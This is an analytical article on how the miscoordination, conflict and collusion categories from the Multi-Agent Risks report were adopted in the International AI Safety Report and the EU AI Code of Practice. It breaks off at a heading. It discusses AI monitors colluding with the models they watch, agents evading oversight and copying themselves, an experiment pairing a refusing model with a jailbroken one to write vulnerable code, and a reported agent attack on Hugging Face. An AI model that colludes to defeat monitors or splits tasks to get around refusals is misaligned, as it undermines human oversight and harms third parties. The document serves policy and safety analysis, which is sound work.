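# Uptake of multi-agent AI risk categories in governance and safety frameworks

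## The three categories and how uptake is judged

An AI agent is a system that can plan and take actions, such as running code, placing orders or sending messages, with little supervision. Several agents that interact and adapt to one another form a multi-agent system, whether they serve one principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) or many. Trading programs on a stock exchange are a familiar example. A newer one is the coding agents at a software company where every engineer has an agent and all the agents queue for the same computing cluster.

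Research on AI safety has mostly dealt with one system at a time. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that this misses a class of dangers, and they sorted the failures of interacting agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published the report in February 2025. Its announcement, *New Report*, recommends the report to policymakers as well as researchers.

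Whether policymakers and companies have taken up the categories is judged here by the documents that guide work on the most capable models. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is a scientific synthesis with editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, sets out how providers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The leading developers also publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which severe risks they track in their models and what they do when a model reaches a threshold.

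### Why safe agents do not make a safe group

The Multi-Agent Risks report has 44 authors, led by Lewis Hammond of the foundation and the University of Oxford. Most of the others are academics, but some are affiliated with Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta. The project grew out of discussions in 2023 with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Ideas could reach policy through ties like these without being cited. However, according to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, let alone endorsement by an organisation.

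Hammond and colleagues' central claim is that capable, aligned agents can still produce disastrous results together, even when their objectives are very similar. Alignment here means only that an agent acts on the values and preferences of its principal. As a rough analogy, two drivers who both want to get home unhurt can still collide if they disagree only about which side of the road to use.

Conflict between agents often starts with their principals. Agents that faithfully serve two rival firms will inherit the rivalry, and making either agent more loyal won't remove it. The authors concede that agents can do little when their principals are badly at odds, but they think that pure win-or-lose situations are fairly rare and that well-meaning people often get drawn into damaging fights that better cooperation could have prevented.

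Models can also be more capable in combination. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. When asked to generate vulnerable code, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. Success rose to 43% when the task was split between Claude 3 Opus and a jailbroken Llama 2 70B, so that each handled the parts it was able and willing to do. A developer that tested only its own model would have found little cause for concern. However, an adversary directs the splitting in this experiment, so it is stronger evidence about combining models than about agents that start cooperating unprompted.

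A third illustration is weaker. The authors had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite they checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They present this as an effect of networks of agents, but one model did all the rewriting, and a single agent that revised its own text eight times might cause a similar decline. If so, the case falls outside the authors' own scope, which excludes any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. That exclusion is a good rule and works just as well for policy texts.

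The authors say that most of these risks had not yet emerged when they wrote, but that statement is now out of date. *Worse Together* (2026), a study of teams in which each user has a separate agent, lists the attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-hosting company Hugging Face among the serious harms that multi-agent systems have already caused.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents that we did not want. Miscoordination and conflict are both failures to cooperate when we wanted the agents to. In miscoordination the agents have identical objectives, while in conflict their objectives differ but overlap. No category covers failed cooperation between agents with completely opposed objectives, because one agent can gain only what another loses, so cooperation would have no joint benefit.

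"Identical" is meant strictly. Two agents that want the same prize have symmetric objectives, and only one of them can win it. Two agents on a team that wins or loses as a whole have identical ones. Conflict, on the other hand, is wider than in everyday speech. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome off the Pareto frontier, which means that some other available outcome would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. They give this in words; in symbols, let $u_i(o)$ be the value of outcome $o$ by agent $i$'s own objective. Agents with mixed objectives that end up at $o$ are in conflict if there is an available $o^*$ with

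$$u_i(o^*) \ge u_i(o) \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad u_j(o^*) > u_j(o) \text{ for at least one } j.$$

Miscoordination is the same shortfall when all agents share a single $u$, so the condition simplifies to $u(o^*) > u(o)$. Collusion has no such formula. The agents may be doing very well by their own standards, and their cooperation is a failure from the standpoint of others, such as customers who pay more.

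The paper demonstrates miscoordination with a driving experiment. Two GPT-3.5 models were fine-tuned, one on US driving rules, which require cars to pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, which require them to pull to the left. GPT-4 generated the training examples, and people reviewed them. In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A GPT-4 Vision model described the scene in text, and the two driving models each chose a move, such as changing to the right lane or holding speed. A run counted as a failure if their moves clashed and blocked the ambulance. The models trained on different national conventions failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for GPT-3.5 models without the fine-tuning.

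The experiment shows that two agents can each follow a good rule, want the same thing and still fail together. The 77.5% figure is not a forecast, because the experimenters trained the conflict into the models and gave them no chance to communicate. They also say that the set-up may not reflect real cars with complex sensors and continuous control.

GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the authors expected miscoordination to ease as systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They thought conflict and collusion might get worse with capability. So far, miscoordination hasn't gone away. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that are anchored to different cultural norms and may never settle on a shared plan within a limited number of exchanges, even though, unlike the drivers, they can talk to each other. *Worse Together* reports that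 giving each user a separate agent can create coordination problems and make the group's results worse. The users there may want different things, though, so part of what it describes belongs under conflict.

GovSim is a good example of conflict proper. In this benchmark, language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Each agent gains by taking more, but all of them would be better off showing restraint, because they all lose if the resource collapses. Hammond and colleagues report that when Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, even the most advanced kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

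The collusion example comes from German petrol stations, which in 2017 began to adopt software that sets prices using data on competitors, past prices and the weather. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all non-monopoly markets. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude, though this is an inference from the higher margins. They also worry about collusion in the oversight of AI. Many proposals for controlling advanced AI use one model to monitor another, and this fails if the two models cooperate.

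Later writers have simplified these definitions. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), which calls the Multi-Agent Risks report perhaps the most comprehensive review of its subject, defines conflict simply as failure when goals differ. The foundation's own announcement does much the same, and both drop the Pareto condition. It would be unfair to hold a policy text to a stricter standard than that announcement.

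The meaning of "collusion" has shifted further. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), it means that agents coordinate to get round safety constraints that bind each of them, which excludes the petrol station example. *Colosseum* (2026) keeps the idea of undesirable cooperation but looks for it in teams that are supposed to cooperate, where some members have hidden objectives. This blurs the line between collusion and conflict, because such a case could count as conflict within the whole team but is collusion among the members who secretly work together. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists the "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge in the field. Since the definition depends on what outsiders want, I doubt that sharper wording alone would solve this problem.

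It matters which of the failures a document names, because the remedies differ. Another paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI* (2026), a governance proposal, treats miscoordination as a "proper failure" that shared standards and better error handling can reduce. It attributes conflict and collusion to what the agents are maximising, and argues that safety training will not reliably stop them. It even says that under certain conditions agents will inevitably drift into such behaviour. This claim is stronger than anything in the Multi-Agent Risks report, which still counts cooperative dispositions, learned in training, among the promising research directions. Although the claim is overstated, a technical standard for how agents exchange messages would still be a sensible response to miscoordination but a poor one to price-fixing.

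Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures: information asymmetries, network effects (small changes in the connections between agents that shift the whole group's behaviour), selection pressures that favour bad traits, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and multi-agent security. They say that the list is not exhaustive and that some factors overlap.

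### What the authors asked of policymakers

Many multi-agent risks are collective action problems, in which each party gains by leaving the effort to others. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect private companies to do too little on their own, and they set out seven lines of action for governance. Calling these requests slightly overstates them, because most of the sentences describe what governments "could" do.

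Evaluation bears most directly on safety frameworks and codes. Developers test their models in isolation, and the authors want tests of how agents behave with other agents. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out which specific chains of events such tests should look for. Agents from different companies will also meet in the real world, so the companies would have to test together, which commercial secrecy makes difficult. The authors suggest that AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could help arrange joint testing.

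Next, the authors propose more documentation. A model card describes one trained model, and they would add records of how models, datasets and applications depend on one another, as well as reports on agents that keep learning after release. They also want infrastructure for agents: IDs that let others recognise an agent, communication protocols for safety-critical settings, and ways to undo what an agent has done. They expect that companies will build the profitable parts but may neglect incident reporting and monitoring, which could justify government support.

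They see two gaps in liability. If neither the developer nor the user of an agent intended a harm or could reasonably have expected it, perhaps nobody is liable. If several agents contributed, a court has to divide the responsibility, and joint and several liability (each party answerable for the whole) offers a precedent. Their remaining proposals are funding and prizes for research, measures that let society absorb failures gradually, and restrictions on developing or deploying certain multi-agent systems, though they admit that it is unclear what the restrictions should be or whether they are feasible.

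The Cooperative AI Foundation has since revised this list. Its *New Memo*, published in September 2026 after a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, gives five areas for action: identify, evaluate, monitor, report and incentivise. Agent IDs, evaluations and liability remain from the earlier list. Monitoring and incident reporting, previously placed under infrastructure, are now separate areas. Under evaluation, the announcement names conflict, collusion and adversarial influence but omits miscoordination, so even the foundation does not always use its three categories as a set. The announcement also states that current governance and risk management frameworks are not equipped for system-level risks from interacting agents. The foundation has an interest in saying this, though it does not claim success.

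Judged against these proposals, a document that only defines the three categories, however well, shows little uptake. A regulator that required companies to report incidents between agents would be adopting one of the proposals, even if it used none of the category names.

### Depth and attribution

How far a document goes is its depth of uptake, and it has four steps:

1. Absent. The document has nothing on risks from interacting AI agents.
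2. General mention. It treats interaction among agents as a source of risk but describes none of the three failures.
3. Category named. It names miscoordination, conflict or collusion among AI agents, or describes one of them plainly in other words.
4. Duty. It requires or commits someone to assess or mitigate that failure.

Attribution, meaning whether the document credits the Multi-Agent Risks report for the category, is a separate question. Both the scale and the attribution question are this reference's own, and Hammond and colleagues did not propose them.

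Each category gets its own score, so a text can reach the fourth step on collusion and the first on miscoordination. A warning about cascading errors stays at the second step because it names a risk factor, not a failure. If a text names a failure in one clause and sets the duty in another, as legal texts often do, the two count together. A firm duty to test "interactions between agents" that mentions none of the failures is strictly a general mention, but it may do more good than a paragraph of definitions, so it deserves a note beside the score.

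Here are four invented sentences to try this on.

- "AI agents will increasingly interact, with effects that are hard to predict." This is a general mention, without attribution.
- "Pricing agents run by rival sellers may learn to keep prices high without any instruction to do so." The word collusion never appears, but the description fits, so the sentence reaches the third step. Suppose a footnote credits the Multi-Agent Risks report for the point. Then it has attribution as well, and its depth stays where it was.
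- "Before release, the provider shall test whether the model colludes with other models to evade monitoring." That is a duty, the deepest step, with no attribution at all.
- "The developer shall avoid conflicts of interest when it appoints outside evaluators." Absent, despite the promising word.

The pricing sentence with its footnote and the testing rule show why depth and attribution need separate answers, since a document can cite its source carefully without requiring anything, or bind a whole industry without citing a source. A missing citation is also weak evidence against influence, because rules and company policies often carry few references. A shared term doesn't prove influence either. Hammond and colleagues build on earlier work, including co-author Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, and economists had studied collusion long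 before anyone worried about language models.

Judging uptake requires checking what a citation covers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* credits Hammond and colleagues for the seven risk factors, but then describes collusion in its own narrower way without crediting them. On a strict reading, the paper attributes only the factors to them, not the category.

### Where a word search goes wrong

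Searching a document for the three category names is a quick but unreliable way to check for uptake. It misses the pricing sentence above, as well as texts that refer to "coordination failures" or to agents working at cross-purposes. More often, it returns passages that don't show uptake.

"Conflict" produces the most false matches, because documents on AI risk also use the word for armed conflict, usually meaning wars in which people use AI as a tool, and for conflicts of interest among auditors and evaluators. Conflicts of interest never count as uptake. Armed conflict can count, since Hammond and colleagues give warfare and legal disputes as classic examples of conflict in their broad sense, but only if the interaction is between AI agents. A sentence about drones on a battlefield does not qualify just because it mentions a war. The military example that Hammond and colleagues use does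 qualify, because it comes from simulations by Rivera and colleagues in which language-model agents controlled eight nation-states. All five of the models tested showed some form of escalation.

The usual false positive for "collusion" is a passage about companies. Firms that meet to fix prices are colluding in the ordinary legal sense, and AI developers would be too if they used a safety agreement as cover for dividing up a market, but in both cases people make the bargain. Price fixing is a genuine example if the sellers' pricing agents arrive at the high price by themselves. "Miscoordination" produces few false positives because the word is rare, but "coordination" is common and mostly refers to governments and regulators.

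Uptake is hardest to judge when a document describes many agents but no failure between them. A developer may present a team of agents as a capability, for example by reporting that its model can direct sub-agents through a long programming task, or by testing whether such a team makes the model better at hacking. Under the taxonomy's scope rule, a danger is not a multi-agent risk if it would be essentially the same with one sufficiently able agent. Describing a team that only does a job faster than one agent therefore does not count towards uptake. A document does count, at least as a general mention, if it describes agents that can jointly get past safeguards that would stop each of them alone. If it also says that the agents cooperate against their overseers' wishes, it has described collusion.

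## The International AI Safety Report before and after February 2025

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments wanted a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. General-purpose AI means models and systems that can perform many different tasks, such as chatbots and coding agents. The interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), covered only this kind of AI, as does the 2026 edition. The report can therefore leave out some cases of collusion, such as the German petrol stations in the Multi-Agent Risks report, which ran software built only to set prices.

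A scientific synthesis can show which risks researchers think are worth bringing to governments' attention, but it is not evidence that any government or company has acted on them. For the February 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the industry reviewers. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had full discretion over the text. If a category appears in the report, the writers chose to include it and kept it after review, but this does not mean that any government agreed to it.

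### The first edition and the two Key Updates

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came out in January 2025, weeks before the Multi-Agent Risks report. The worst outcomes the safety report gives as examples are large-scale unemployment, terrorism enabled by general-purpose AI, and humanity losing control of AI systems. None of these is by definition a failure between agents, although such a short list doesn't reliably show what the report's chapters cover.

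This edition is a useful baseline because it predates the publication of the Multi-Agent Risks report. Any ideas about interacting agents that the two share must have come from older research or from conversations among the people involved. Shared phrases in a later edition could have the same origins, so a citation would be better evidence of the report's influence.

Because a yearly report can't keep up with the field, the team published two shorter Key Updates between editions. The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in October 2025, covers capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio writes in the foreword that new training techniques let AI systems reason step by step and operate autonomously for longer, and that this creates challenges in biological risk, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems. The second Key Update to the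 *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published in November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. According to its foreword, techniques for training safer models and monitoring their outputs have improved, but it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm.

Neither foreword mentions interaction between agents, although both subjects are relevant to it. Agents that work alone for longer will encounter more agents, and anyone who uses AI to monitor AI needs to know whether the two systems might cooperate. Because forewords announce priorities, the omission shows only that interaction between agents was not a headline development eight or nine months after the Multi-Agent Risks report appeared.

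The February 2026 International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) also leaves interacting agents out of its opening list of notable changes since January 2025, which covers capabilities, adoption, biological weapons, cyberattacks, the difficulty of testing, and companies' safety frameworks. The body of the report does discuss them, even though its scope had been narrowed to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping topics such as bias, privacy and copyright. It also cites the Multi-Agent Risks report, which is firmer evidence of uptake than dates alone.

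### All three categories in one sentence

The 2026 edition sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has two sections on malfunctions, one on reliability (2.2.1) and one on loss of control (2.2.2). Miscoordination, conflict and collusion appear in the reliability section, alongside chatbots that invent legal precedents and coding tools that write buggy programs.

The relevant sentence there says that multi-agent systems bring further failure modes "through miscoordination, conflicts, or undesired collusion between agents". It cites Hammond et al. (reference 614) and one other work. The three terms appear in the same order as in the Multi-Agent Risks report, and "undesired" keeps the idea that collusion is cooperation somebody else didn't want.

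Bengio and colleagues don't define any of the three risk categories. They later describe agents as pursuing "either shared or individual goals", which roughly matches the distinction between miscoordination and conflict. They leave out the Pareto condition, but the Cooperative AI Foundation also dropped it from its own announcement.

Reference 614 appears five times, always in this section.

| Claim in the text | Other works cited with it | Category concerned |
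|---|---|---|
| Agents' failures can cause harm without human action or oversight | Three | None |
| Multi-agent systems bring further failure modes | One | Miscoordination, conflict, collusion |
| Agents in a group pursue shared or individual goals | Five | None |
| Errors can spread from one agent to another | Five | None |
| Agents may behave in novel ways together, for example by colluding | None | Collusion |

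The International AI Safety Report attributes miscoordination, conflict and collusion to the Multi-Agent Risks report, but it does so for the first two in only one sentence. It mentions collusion a second time, among the evidence gaps, where it attributes the concern to "some researchers" and cites only the Multi-Agent Risks report. Several people worked on both reports, so the citations are not very surprising.

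In the passage's longest example, by contrast, a lead agent splits a literature review question into parts and gives each to a specialised subagent, and the subagents research them in parallel. This saves time, but one agent's error can spread to the work of the others, and agents built on the same model or using the same tools may fail in the same way at once. Hammond and colleagues would class these problems as risk factors. Part of the example may even fall outside their scope, because a single agent that researched the parts one after another could also carry an early mistake into its conclusions.

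A table of documented reliability problems comes closer to the categories. One row lists multi-agent failure through miscoordination and conflict, and its only example is agents that fail to manage a shared resource because individual incentives clash with collective welfare. Under the definitions in the Multi-Agent Risks report, this example shows only conflict, because miscoordination requires identical objectives, which these agents don't have. The row therefore gives no example of miscoordination.

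The table has no row for collusion. It is meant to list documented problems, so the writers may have thought the evidence of collusion too weak, and their restriction to general-purpose AI excludes the petrol station evidence. However, the shared-resource example comes from a simulation, so a simulation of collusion between language models would have met the same standard.

Bengio and colleagues write that empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems "remains limited", and that the risks may grow as multi-agent systems become more common. Researchers had studied groups of agents in conventional software and in earlier kinds of AI, but it was unclear how far their findings applied to agents based on language models. This was a fair account of research published before December 2025, the edition's cut-off. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after that date.

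The three categories do not appear in the executive summary or in the key points at the top of the reliability section, so only people who read further will find them. The key points mention only that errors can spread and grow as agents interact, which is a general mention on the scale used here. The executive summary's passage on agents warns that they act autonomously and leave people less time to step in, but it does not discuss interactions between agents.

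### What the fishing lake can prove

The shared-resource example is GovSim, the benchmark with the fishing lake. It is the only study supporting the table's row on multi-agent failure.

Suppose that a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and that whatever is left at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. (The numbers are only for illustration.) Five agents fish there. If each takes 10 tonnes, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so they can go on like this forever. In general, if the stock is $R$ and there are $n$ agents, the share $f$ that each can take without shrinking the stock solves

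$$2(R - nf) = R, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{R}{2n}.$$

Now suppose that all five agents take 20 tonnes in the first month. The lake is dead, and each agent has 20 tonnes instead of the 120 it would have had after a year of restraint. Every agent is worse off than it could have been, so this is conflict in the full Pareto sense. One careful agent cannot prevent it. If it takes nothing while the other four take 20 tonnes each, the remaining 20 tonnes grow to 40, and the other four can take all of that the next month.

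GovSim also has five agents, each running its own instance of the same language model, according to the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025). The agents cooperate successfully if they keep extracting the resource over time without using it up.

Piatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Only the largest and most powerful models ever reached a sustainable outcome. Communication between the agents was key to success. The experimenters also disturbed the set-up to test how robust cooperation was. These disturbances increased inequality between the agents and sometimes made cooperation collapse.

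This is decent evidence that language models can ruin a shared resource that they would all do better to preserve. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents fail to cooperate in practice. The agents played a game with clear rules and a visible common stock, and all five were copies of one model. Agents from rival companies might trust each other less, or their differences might stop them from all making the same mistake. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and since the strongest of them did best, newer ones may well do better.

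There is also some doubt about what kind of failure GovSim measures. The *Reproducibility Study* suggests that the agents may overfish because they cannot predict the long-term consequences. One variant of the experiment therefore tells each agent in the prompt that if everyone takes more than the sustainable share, there will be less next month. An agent that needs this reminder is bad at foresight, and its owner would be right to call it unreliable. The better results of stronger models fit this explanation.

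The importance of communication at least partly supports the opposite explanation. An agent needs to talk to its neighbours if it fears they will empty the lake, but not if it has merely miscalculated. An agent that foresees this correctly and takes its fish while some are left may be doing the best it can for its owner.

### Conflict is not always a malfunction

The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, defines reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intended. This definition is an awkward fit for that second kind of agent. If two companies each send an agent to negotiate a contract, and each agent follows its instructions to hold out for a good price, the talks may break down even though several prices would have suited both sides. The taxonomy classes this as conflict, but neither agent has a bug and both negotiated as their users asked.

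The best defence of the placement is that both companies wanted a contract, so they did not get what they intended. Conflict always leaves some benefit unclaimed, so if reliability is about results, the two agents have failed somebody.

To reduce failures, Bengio and colleagues discuss training models on difficult inputs, letting them look up facts in a database, fine-tuning them to be more factual or to reason better, and piloting them in restricted environments. Most of these measures make a single system better at its job, so they are misdirected if the failure arises from how systems interact. For example, a negotiator with a better memory and fewer hallucinations may only become more skilled at refusing to compromise.

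Research on shared resources has moved towards changing the rules between agents instead. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which is set in GovSim, cites work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation as ways to sustain cooperation. These are institutions, so a developer cannot solve the problem by adding them to one model before release.

Placing conflict between agents in the reliability section may also mislead readers about how the risk will change. The section reports that AI systems have generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that many kinds of failure, including hallucinations, have become less likely. Readers could reasonably expect conflict between agents to decline as models improve, too. Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to decline, but thought that conflict and collusion might get worse.

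Collusion fits the heading worst of all, because colluding agents can count as reliable under the 2026 edition's definition. If two sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high, the sellers may be pleased, and the harm falls on customers, who are neither developers nor users of the system.

Multi-agent risks would fit better under systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues define as risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. In this edition, however, the part on systemic risks has only two sections, on the labour market and on human autonomy. Covering multi-agent risks there would have required a third section, which would have contained very little evidence.

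The International AI Safety Report does not claim that its three groups are exhaustive or mutually exclusive. Keeping the multi-agent categories together may also have made them easier to notice than three brief mentions scattered across the report. The heading fits miscoordination, because agents that share an objective and fail to achieve it are not working as intended as a group. It can be stretched to cover conflict when one company owns all the agents or when the agents fail for lack of foresight. Collusion should at least have had a cross-reference to another section.

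### AI overseers and the missing collusion risk

The obvious place for that cross-reference was the next section, on loss of control, which covers scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. "One or more" could include groups of agents, but the section discusses what a single system might do. Bengio and colleagues list the abilities it would need, such as deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, evading oversight and copying itself to other machines, but they do not list getting help from another AI system.

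Several of the proposed defences rely on one AI system to watch another. The section describes scalable oversight, in which some AI systems oversee others, but does not discuss Hammond and colleagues' warning that the two sides might collude. It also mentions research on AI without goals of its own, which could add a layer of oversight for agents that are not fully trusted. Such a monitor would presumably have no reason to collude, though the section does not mention this advantage.

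The same gap affects the chapter on risk management. Bengio and colleagues present "defence-in-depth" there as an important approach. Since no safeguard is perfect, they say developers should combine several independent ones, so that one catches what another misses. If each of two monitors misses a dangerous action 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 1% of the time. More generally, $n$ independent layers that each miss with probability $p$ will all miss with probability $p^n$.

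That calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently. Two monitors built on the same model may share blind spots, in which case both could miss the action in close to 10% of cases. If they cooperate with the model they are meant to watch, the figure could be as high as 100%. The reliability section notes that agents with a common base model may fail together, but the passage on layered defences does not take this into account.

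The risk-management chapter comes closest to the subject when it discusses dependence on a few models. A fault in one model can spread to every application built on it, and even models that different companies developed separately may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways. This problem is serious, but it can arise without the applications interacting. None of the three categories appears in the sections on institutional challenges, risk-management practices and technical safeguards.

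Some ideas from the Multi-Agent Risks report appear elsewhere without its categories. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues note that tests generally assess individual tools, while a real project might involve several AI systems. The experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus with a jailbroken Llama model led to a similar conclusion. In the section on future capabilities, Bengio and colleagues warn that common software tests may overstate progress, partly because the tasks leave out coordination among several agents. Neither passage cites Hammond and colleagues, and the points are general enough that the writers may have reached them independently.

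### Why it stops short of a duty

All three categories reach the third step on the scale of depth, because the 2026 edition names them and credits the Multi-Agent Risks report for them. They could not have gone further, because the International AI Safety Report states that it makes no specific policy recommendations. It repeats this for the part on risk management, which describes what developers and governments do without advising them to do it. No risk in the report can reach the duty step, however severe the writers think it is, so the lack of a duty is not a fault in how the report treats interacting agents.

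The International AI Safety Report describes some of the measures that Hammond and colleagues had proposed. It states that monitoring how agents interact with tools and with one another would make oversight more effective and help people analyse incidents, but that methods for collecting this information automatically are still being developed. It also mentions new standards for agent communication, including Google's Agent2Agent protocol. On liability, it notes that when several agents are involved, it may be hard to establish when and how a failure occurred. The section on technical safeguards refers to work on identifying and verifying agents when they deal with outside systems, which overlaps with the proposal for agent IDs.

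Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are limited and lack common standards. The efforts they name to fill this gap are the US standards institute's tests of whether attackers can hijack an agent, a set of capability indicators from the OECD, and a toolkit from the UK AI Security Institute for running agents in a closed environment. They describe none of these as a test of how agents behave in a group. A regulator who wanted developers to check for collusion could cite the 2026 edition as evidence that the risk deserves attention, but would have to look elsewhere for a test to require.

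## The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which sets duties for AI companies, included the three categories seven months before that edition came out. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", which roughly means the most advanced models on the EU market. These providers must test their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. According to the Code, they can rely on its Safety and Security chapter to meet these obligations. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55. Even for signatories, adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

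The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the *Safety & Security Chapter*. In an accompanying statement, they write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They give OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models concerned. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough for these duties to apply if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (elementary calculations), but the experts cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years.

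Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks "including their sources". The Code covers interacting agents under this phrase. It lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as sources of systemic risk rather than as systemic risks in their own right, so signatories have much lighter duties concerning them.

### What Appendix 1 lists

The final text of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) describes systemic risks in a four-part appendix. Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Appendix 1.2 covers the nature of the risks, such as how fast they develop and whether they can set off chain reactions. Neither part mentions interaction between AI systems. Chain reactions among agents would belong with the risk factors in the Multi-Agent Risks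 report, but chain reactions also happen without agents, so their mention in Appendix 1.2 does not count as uptake.

Appendix 1.3 lists the sources. It begins with 14 model capabilities, including hacking, long-horizon planning and evading human oversight. None of them is an ability to bargain, cooperate or coordinate with other AI systems. Ten propensities follow, meaning tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways, and the last two are the entries that matter here:

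- (9) "'colluding' with other AI models/systems"
- (10) "mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models/systems"

A third list, of 13 affordances and contextual factors, includes "interactions with other AI models and/or AI systems". It also includes other AI systems among the tools a model may be able to use. Both are general mentions on the scale used here.

Appendix 1.4 lists four specified systemic risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. None of the four descriptions mentions failures between agents.

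Entries 9 and 10 pass the tests for false matches, since the other party in both is explicitly an AI model or system. However, the glossary defines "deception" but none of the three terms. The quotation marks around "colluding" reveal little about its meaning. Samwald and colleagues also put them around "hallucinate" and "power-seeking", presumably because they were wary of words that suggest human intentions.

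The Code does not define "colluding", so the term is broad enough to cover both pricing agents that keep prices high and a monitor that hides the misbehavior of the model it is supposed to watch. "Conflict" has no Pareto condition and shares an entry with miscoordination. A signatory could reasonably treat conflict and miscoordination as one topic, even though they need different remedies.

The term "propensity" fits collusion best among these failures, because a model may well tend to collude with many different partners. Miscoordination is harder to attribute to one model. In the driving experiment from the Multi-Agent Risks report, the model trained on US rules would probably have coordinated well with others trained on the same rules. To test for miscoordination, a provider has to choose the other models, and the Code gives no advice on which to choose.

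### Older than the Multi-Agent Risks report

The entries took shape in the last weeks of 2024. The first draft of the Code came out on 14 November and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already included collusion, but in a narrower sense. Its list of dangerous propensities ends with "'Colluding' with other AI models/systems to do so". "To do so" must refer to the previous entry, which is about pursuing goals, resisting changes to them and seeking power. The collusion entry therefore covers models that help each other gain power or escape correction, but not the case of the German petrol stations. The list doesn't include miscoordination or conflict.

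Five weeks later, the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained both entries in their final wording. It dropped "to do so", which meant collusion was no longer tied to power-seeking, and added the entry on miscoordination and conflict. It also added "interactions with other AI models or systems" to the contextual factors. The drafters' note explaining the changes to this part of the draft mentions none of these.

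Nor is it clear who suggested the additions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, records 354 submissions in response to the first draft, and the idea could have come from any of them or from the drafters themselves. It cannot have come from the published Multi-Agent Risks report, because all three terms were in the Code by December 2024 and the report appeared the following February. (Contact before publication is another matter.)

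The final text does not credit anyone for the three terms. It cites little outside research, though it does name a RAND report on protecting model weights. The March draft, however, credits its definition of "open-weight" to the January 2025 edition of the Safety Report.

The entries barely changed after December, but the duties attached to the list of sources did.

| Version | What signatories had to do with the sources of risk |
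|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Map the sources that could lead to an identified risk, provide indicators for each, and sort them into tiers of severity |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Consider the listed sources when analysing the risks they had identified |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Describe the sources in every risk scenario, using at least the Code's list |
| Final text, July 2025 | Use the list when working out which risks, beyond the four specified ones, are systemic |

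Under the November draft, a company that thought collusion could lead to loss of control would have needed a way to measure collusion and a defined level of severity that it considered intolerable without safeguards. The final text requires neither for a source of risk in itself. I don't read this as a retreat on interacting agents in particular, because the change affected every source on the list, including hacking ability. The November draft also stated that any measure might be removed or modified. Still, the Code's coverage of interacting agents grew while the duties attached to the list became lighter.

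### What an entry requires of a signatory

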